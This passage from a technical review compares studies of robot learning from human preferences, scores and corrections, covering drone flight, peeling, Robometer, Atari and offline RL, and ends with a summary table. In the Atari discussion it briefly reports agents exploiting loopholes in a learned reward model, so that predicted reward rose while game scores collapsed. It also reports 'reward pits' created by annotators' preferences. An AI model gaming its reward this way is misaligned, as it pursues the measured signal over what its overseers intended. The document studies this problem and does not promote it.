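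Using the trained robot also requires a person to choose a target for each criterion, and Torne and colleagues list automating this choice as future work. Setting every target to the highest score may call for behaviour unlike anything in the recordings. The policy accepts only the criteria it was trained with, although the reward model can take new wording.

### Replications and related evidence

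No independent replication seems to exist yet. In July 2026, a month after publication, the paper by Torne and colleagues had no comments and no linked models or data sets on its page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Some later projects also split their judgements of robot attempts, but they don't test the same claim. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) gives each attempt five scores, including safety and manipulation quality, which a program calculates from contact records and motion data. In *FLORA* (2026), people grade each step of a task against a written rubric, and a model learns to reproduce the grades.

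The older driving study by Basu and colleagues separates the causes better, because they used the answers to train a single reward both with and without the feature questions. The questions still improved the driving, so more detailed answers can help even when the system acts on a single score.

Claru lists the toast recordings with 2,671 preference labels under a licence that allows free reuse. The paper reports roughly 1,477 criterion labels, so the data sets may have grown or may include other labels. Other researchers could use the data to count how often the two attempts in a pair won on different criteria, which would show how common the conflict between fingers and spatula was.

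## Where single comparisons have and have not produced good policies

Torne and colleagues trained good policies from single comparisons on simulated object rearrangement, while on the toast task single comparisons produced policies that almost never worked. Other researchers' results are just as uneven, and task length alone doesn't explain them. The successful and unsuccessful projects also differ in who gave the labels, how many they gave, whether they saw clips or whole attempts, and what else the robot learned from. The last difference needs particular care because several papers call scores or corrections "preferences".

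### Acrobatic flight from 1,000 comparisons

The clearest recent success with human labels is in drone flight. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues taught a simulated quadrotor the powerloop, a vertical circle in which the drone turns upside down at the top. One annotator viewed 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips and labelled 1,000 of them, but couldn't decide on the other 64. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The policy then flew continuous loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The researchers taught it a vertical figure-eight in the same way, with no hand-written reward or demonstrations. But the annotator also chose which saved version of the looping policy to fly, a judgement beyond the 1,000 comparisons.

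The annotator gave one overall verdict per pair, although a loop can be judged on several criteria, such as shape, smoothness and timing. Single comparisons can therefore work even when a task has several criteria. Perhaps these criteria rarely conflict, since a drone that flies a round loop probably also flies it smoothly.

For comparison, Merk and colleagues wrote a reward by hand that favours speed along the circle and penalises leaving the circle's plane or giving jerky commands. The annotator marked 76 pairs as ties. In 561 of the other 924 pairs (60.7%), the clip the annotator preferred also scored higher under this reward, where chance would give about 50%. They conclude that hand-written rewards miss much of what people value in a manoeuvre.

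Some of the disagreement may come from the single annotator answering inconsistently, and the paper reports no repeated pairs to check this against. The program also picked many of the pairs because its reward models made conflicting predictions about them, so these were probably harder to judge than average. But inconsistency is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. If the hand-written reward were exactly right and the annotator erred in the other 39% of pairs, then by the earlier estimate for close pairs, the 924 labels would carry about as much information as 42 error-free ones, which seems very little for learning to fly a loop.

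The paper's other results come from a program that picks the clip with the higher hand-written reward. They test REC, a method that trains five reward models and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Write $\mu_i$ for the mean predicted reward of clip $i$, summed over its steps, and $s_{i,t}$ for the standard deviation among the five models at step $t$. REC replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

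$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sum_t s_{1,t}^2+\sum_t s_{2,t}^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose two 60-step clips differ by 1.0 in total. If the models' standard deviation is 0.05 at every step, the predicted probability is 0.97. If it is 0.2, the probability falls to 0.68, so the same difference counts for less when the models are unsure. REC also adds a random bonus to the reward where the models disagree, which encourages exploration, and before each retraining it resets the model that predicts the newest labels worst.

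| Training on the powerloop, 1,000 program labels | Average best score (standard deviation, three runs) |
|---|---|
| Standard preference method | 239 (158) |
| With the uncertainty formula | 281 (187) |
| With the formula and the exploration bonus | 154 (174) |
| REC, which also resets models | 382 (81) |
| Hand-written reward used directly | 432 (191) |

The paper's main comparison, in which REC reached 88.4% of the hand-written reward's performance and the standard preference method reached 55.2%, comes from this table. With three runs each, the gap between them is only about 1.4 standard errors. In the paper's discussion, the researchers attribute the largest gains to the new formula and the bonus, but on the drone the bonus lowered the score and the improvement came from resetting the models. Every configuration they flew on the real drone completed loops, including the standard preference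 method, though they flew only the best policy of each kind.

### A peeling robot that used scores

*How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that peels cucumbers, apples and potatoes. The robot first learned to peel from 50 to 200 demonstrations. One expert then graded the thickness of the peel about twice a second, using six categories, and gave each stroke of the knife an overall score from 0 to 9. These scores were used to train a small correction to the robot's movements. The paper calls them "preference labels", but nobody compared two recordings, so the robot's success isn't evidence for single comparisons.

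The project offers evidence on how detailed feedback needs to be. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting policy with coarser feedback and ran five trials of each version.

| Feedback for fine-tuning | Apple | Potato |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Graded reward for every step | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Good-or-bad reward for every step | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Graded reward for every 60 steps | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
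| Graded reward for the whole stroke | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The robot performed worse with rewards for whole strokes than with imitation alone. This fits the argument that one number per recording gives too little information about its steps, but the two-level reward, which covers every step, did even worse. The individual figures are also unreliable. Fine-tuning on only the expert's 0-to-9 score, which also gives one number per stroke, succeeded in none of the apple trials and three of the potato trials, the reverse of the pattern in the last row. A peeling stroke is a single motion, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks with several stages.

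### Comparisons that no person made

Robometer is a general-purpose reward model for robots. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. A program built all its comparisons from information that the recordings already had:

- An expert demonstration beats a failed attempt at the same task, and an attempt with more recorded progress beats one with less.
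- A recording of the requested task beats a recording of a different task.
- A demonstration played forwards beats the same demonstration with part of it rewound.

Robometer relies less on comparisons than the usual method does. It is trained with three losses, one each for comparisons, progress at each frame, and success. The comparison loss trains a separate output that takes both recordings as input, while the robot's reward comes from the progress output, which takes only one. A comparison can therefore affect the reward only through the parts of the network that the outputs share.

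That influence was still large. Liang and colleagues measured how well the rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in 976 new recordings from laboratories whose data the model had not seen. They used Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

| Training | Ranking of attempts | Order of frames within successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
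| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| With comparisons that include failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Comparisons hardly changed the ordering of frames within an attempt, which can already be learned from progress labels. They improved the ranking between attempts, where progress labels from successful demonstrations don't help because every demonstration ends at 100%. However, comparing an expert attempt with a failed one gives the same information as a success label, and this experiment doesn't show whether labeling the failures would have worked as well.

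Liang and colleagues then used Robometer's rewards to improve $\pi_0$, a pretrained robot policy, with reinforcement learning on a real arm. Success rose from 20% to 85% on a single-stage task and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. RoboReward, a competing model that rates progress from 1 to 5, reached 55% and 20% on the same tasks. On the two-stage task, another vision-language model split the instruction into stages and Robometer determined when to move to the next, so its reward did not have to compare one stage with the other. The two reward models differ in their training data as well as their losses. When trained on RoboReward's data, Robometer scored 0.55 on the ranking test against 0.47 to 0.50 for two versions of RoboReward, a much smaller lead than the full model had. How much the comparisons contributed to the real-robot results is unknown, because Liang and colleagues tested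 the versions without them only in simulation.

In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) still relied on comparisons, but a machine made many of them. Their method, ROVED, uses a small model to score how closely a camera image matches a phrase such as "open the door". It totals the scores for each of two 50-step segments and marks the segment with the higher total as preferred. An oracle, which can be a person or a large vision-language model, compares only some of the pairs.

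To choose those pairs, ROVED applies RIME's filter to the machine labels, but sends some of the doubtful pairs to the oracle instead of ignoring them all. The oracle's answers also help retrain the image-matching model.

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight simulated tasks, including opening doors, closing drawers and pressing a button, with five runs each. ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle answers on most tasks and 80% fewer on the drawer-opening task. When the image-matching model had already adapted to a related task, 2,500 answers worked as well as 25,000. Machine labels alone failed on these tasks. Ghosh and colleagues don't say who or what the oracle was in the main experiments, so the results aren't evidence about human answers.

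The standard for PEBBLE was also modest. For each task, the researchers tried budgets between 1,000 and 30,000 answers and looked for the smallest with which it succeeded more than half the time. In the test with a related task, PEBBLE used 25,000 answers for a task with a single goal. A person taking 3 to 5 seconds per answer would need 21 to 35 hours to give them. A large vision-language model doesn't save much time. At about 5 seconds per query, the 20,000 queries in one of their baselines take 28 hours.

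### Two early responses to multi-step tasks

Researchers recognised early that preference-based methods had trouble with long tasks. In *Skill Preferences*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated kitchen robot to complete several manipulation steps. They used a model of human preferences to extract good skills from a large set of recorded demonstrations, some of them poor. The robot then learned to use these skills for new tasks with further human feedback. They report that this substantially outperformed both the leading reinforcement learning methods that used human preferences and methods that extracted skills without them.

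Skills could help even without making the answers to comparisons clearer. If each skill lasts 10 steps, a 1,200-step attempt at laying the table needs 120 decisions instead of 1,200. A robot that tries skills at random will also pick things up far more often than one that sends random commands to its motors. The advantage over earlier preference methods therefore combines the effects of the feedback and the demonstrations the skills were learned from.

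*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) uses human comparisons to decide where the robot should explore, not to define the reward. A model called the goal selector learns from these comparisons which of the states reached so far are promising starting points for reaching the goal. The policy takes the robot to one of these states, the breadcrumb, and the robot then acts at random for a while. The policy then trains on the recording, relabeled so that a state the robot happened to reach counts as the one it was trying to reach.

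Suppose the robot was meant to place a plate in front of the chair but left it at the edge of the table. After relabelling, the recording is a correct example of how to put a plate at the edge. A wrong answer from a person can send the robot to an unhelpful place and waste time, but it doesn't directly train the policy to treat a bad action as good. Hovering doesn't raise the policy's reward either, because the selector's scores aren't used as reward.

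### Stages that the robot never reaches

Both methods address the fact that people can compare only what the robot has done, a limit that can look like a weakness of the labels. Suppose an untrained robot must place the plate, fork and knife before it can start on the glass, and has a 20% chance of placing each. It reaches the glass in 8 of 1,000 attempts, and both attempts in a random pair reach it in about one pair in 15,600. The reward model will learn almost nothing about placing the glass, even if people judge every pair perfectly and identify exactly which step was wrong. If the robot first imitates demonstrations and this raises each probability to 70%, both attempts reach the glass in about 12% of pairs.

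Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested adding demonstrations to comparisons on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They included Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these games are hard to explore. A program that knew the game score answered up to 6,800 comparisons of 25-step clips, and each setting had three runs. Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and more comparisons didn't help in Hero. Adding demonstrations greatly improved its performance in all three. On Qbert, the agent did better with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone.

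The labels came from the same error-free program in both conditions, so human inconsistency can't explain the failures. Demonstrations supply better clips, but the player also imitates them. On Montezuma's Revenge and Hero, demonstrations with comparisons did better than imitation alone, so the comparisons became useful once the player could reach the relevant parts of the game. On Private Eye, however, adding comparisons to imitation seriously reduced the score unless the program also labeled demonstration clips as preferred to the player's early clips.

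Human annotators did no better at guiding exploration. They tended to prefer clips in which the player seemed to be heading somewhere interesting. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", where the player repeated fruitless behaviour because it looked promising. People giving overall verdicts on a long task may also favour behaviour that only looks promising.

An experimenter can test for this problem by training the same algorithm on the true reward. If it still fails, better labels won't be enough. On the drone, even the hand-written reward gave very different scores from run to run, with a standard deviation of 191 around an average of 432. Merk and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since policies often got stuck after half a flip. Exploration may also explain part of the standard preference method's poor average.

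Poor exploration doesn't explain every failure. When Luan and colleagues gave PEBBLE 20 times as many labels on the door-opening task, its success rose from 20% to 93%, so the number of labels was clearly limiting it. On the toast task, all the methods had the same 148 demonstrations, and the method with several criteria succeeded in 14 of 20 trials. The robot could therefore reach the end of the task, so something other than exploration must explain why single comparisons produced only two successes.

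### Does detailed feedback remove the problem of length?

If vague verdicts were the only problem with long tasks, more specific feedback should solve it. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm with a person who could take over the controls at any moment. Each intervention compares the action the person took with the one the robot proposed in the same state. This comparison requires no credit assignment within a segment and can't mix up two stages of the task.

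Write $a_p$ for the person's action, $a_w$ for the rejected action and $\tilde a$ for an action from the current policy. The method adds to the policy's loss the term

$$\beta(s)\,\bigl(\lVert \tilde a - a_p\rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w\rVert\bigr),$$

which pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from its own earlier proposal. The weight $\beta(s)$ shrinks once the policy's action looks as good as the person's. The robot also learned from a few demonstrations and from a reward of 1 for completing the task.

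| Task | OHP-RL success | Average time | Success of HACO, which ignores the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 100% | 2.4 s | 0% |
| Pushing a ball | 70% | 6.3 s | 6% |
| Moving a sandbag | 68% | 7.8 s | 4% |

Mo and colleagues say learning became harder as the horizon grew. The figures are consistent with that, but the tasks also differ in other ways. A ball rolls unpredictably and a sandbag changes shape in the gripper, and either property could lower success even without a longer horizon. All three tasks are also short, at under 8 seconds.

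Even step-by-step corrections weren't enough on their own. When Mo and colleagues removed the part of the training that used the task reward to improve the policy, success at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%. The corrections cover what to do at the moments when a person steps in, while the reward measures whether the whole attempt worked.

### When offline training hides a bad reward

In offline training, researchers can make the opposite mistake and credit a poor reward for a good policy. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2023) argues that offline training can succeed even with wrong rewards. Shin and colleagues raised a similar concern about preference benchmarks that year.

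Offline algorithms can't try new actions, so most of them stay close to the recorded behaviour or assume the worst about anything else. If nearly all the recordings are good, a policy that stays close to them will be good whatever the reward is. Assuming the worst can help even when many recordings are bad. Suppose recordings of a one-legged robot stop whenever it falls. The data then contain nothing after a fall, so an algorithm that assumes the worst avoids falling, even if every reward in the data is zero.

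Some benchmarks are more open to this problem than others. On the robot-arm tasks of Kim and colleagues, policies trained on the true reward scored only 6 points higher than those trained on the standard learned reward, so these tasks are a weak test of learned rewards. In their mazes, policies trained on the true reward scored almost three times as high, so the reward clearly mattered. Training once with a reward of zero would show how much of a result comes from the recordings alone.

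This explanation does not fit other offline results, which depend too heavily on the reward. On the peeling robot, the wrong kind of reward reduced success from 60% and 80% to zero. Liang and colleagues trained another arm on a mixture of expert and clumsy recordings, and Robometer's rewards gave on average 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative. Torne and colleagues included policies that only imitate, which serve a similar purpose to a zero-reward test. Single comparisons added 9 points over imitation on the table task and nothing on the toast task.

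Online training offers less protection against a bad reward than training on a fixed set of recordings, because the robot can try new behavior and keep whatever scores well. When Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on a finished reward model without collecting more labels, the agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye found loopholes, and their game scores collapsed while the predicted reward rose. The drone's success is therefore better evidence for the labels than a similar result from good recordings would be.

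### The cases side by side

The number of labels predicts success poorly. Seventy human comparisons were enough for object rearrangement, but 1,492 weren't enough for the toast task. Two conditions were more common in the successes. Either a short clip showed whether the robot was achieving its goal, as with the drone, or the robot could already reach the important parts of the task, thanks to demonstrations or a pretrained policy. Failures occurred when neither condition held, as in Montezuma's Revenge, but the toast task failed even with demonstrations. Its attempts differed in hygiene and in how well the toast ended up on the plate, and labelers had to judge both with a single preference.

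The effects of clip length and task type are hard to separate because people compared short clips to train robots on tasks with one continuous goal, while Torne and colleagues used whole attempts for tasks with several stages. None of these studies gave the same multi-stage task to two groups of annotators, one watching clips and the other whole attempts. They also didn't test the most demanding version of the method, in which people's single comparisons must teach a robot a multi-stage task without demonstrations. The table includes the peeling and intervention studies because their feedback is often grouped with comparisons.

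| Task | Goal or criteria | Feedback | Other supervision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip in simulation, Christiano and colleagues | One repeated motion | 900 human comparisons of short clips | None | Learned the backflip |
| Drone loops, Merk and colleagues | Shape, smoothness and timing of one repeated motion | 1,000 comparisons of 1.25-second clips by one person | Annotator chose the final policy | Flew loops on a real drone |
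| Opening a door with PEBBLE, Luan and colleagues | One goal | 10,000 program comparisons of 50-step clips | None | 93% success |
| Eight short arm tasks, Ghosh and colleagues | One goal each | 30,000 comparisons of 50-step clips by a machine and an oracle | Written task description | Matched PEBBLE with 50–80% fewer oracle answers |
| Two-stage arm task, Liang and colleagues | Completing each stage | Comparisons built automatically from recordings | Progress and success labels, pretrained policy, separate stages | Success rose from 20% to 70% |
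| Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues | Game score | Up to 6,800 program comparisons of 25-step clips | None | No progress |
| The same game | Game score | The same | Demonstrations | Better than imitation alone |
| Kitchen tasks, Wang and colleagues | Several subtasks | Human preferences | Recorded demonstrations | Substantially better than earlier preference methods |
| Object rearrangement, Torne and colleagues | Five criteria | 70 human comparisons of whole attempts | 300 demonstrations | 73% success, against 4% for imitation |
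| Laying a table, Torne and colleagues | Five criteria | 1,625 human comparisons of whole attempts | 100 demonstrations | Score of 0.77, against 0.68 for imitation |
| Plating toast, Torne and colleagues | Five criteria | 1,492 human comparisons of whole attempts | 148 demonstrations | 10% success, against 15% for imitation |
| Peeling, Lin and colleagues | Thickness and overall quality of one stroke | Scores from one expert, no comparisons | 50–200 demonstrations | All trials succeeded on familiar produce |
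| Three contact tasks, Mo and colleagues | Safe completion | Human corrections of single actions | Success reward and demonstrations | 68–100% success |
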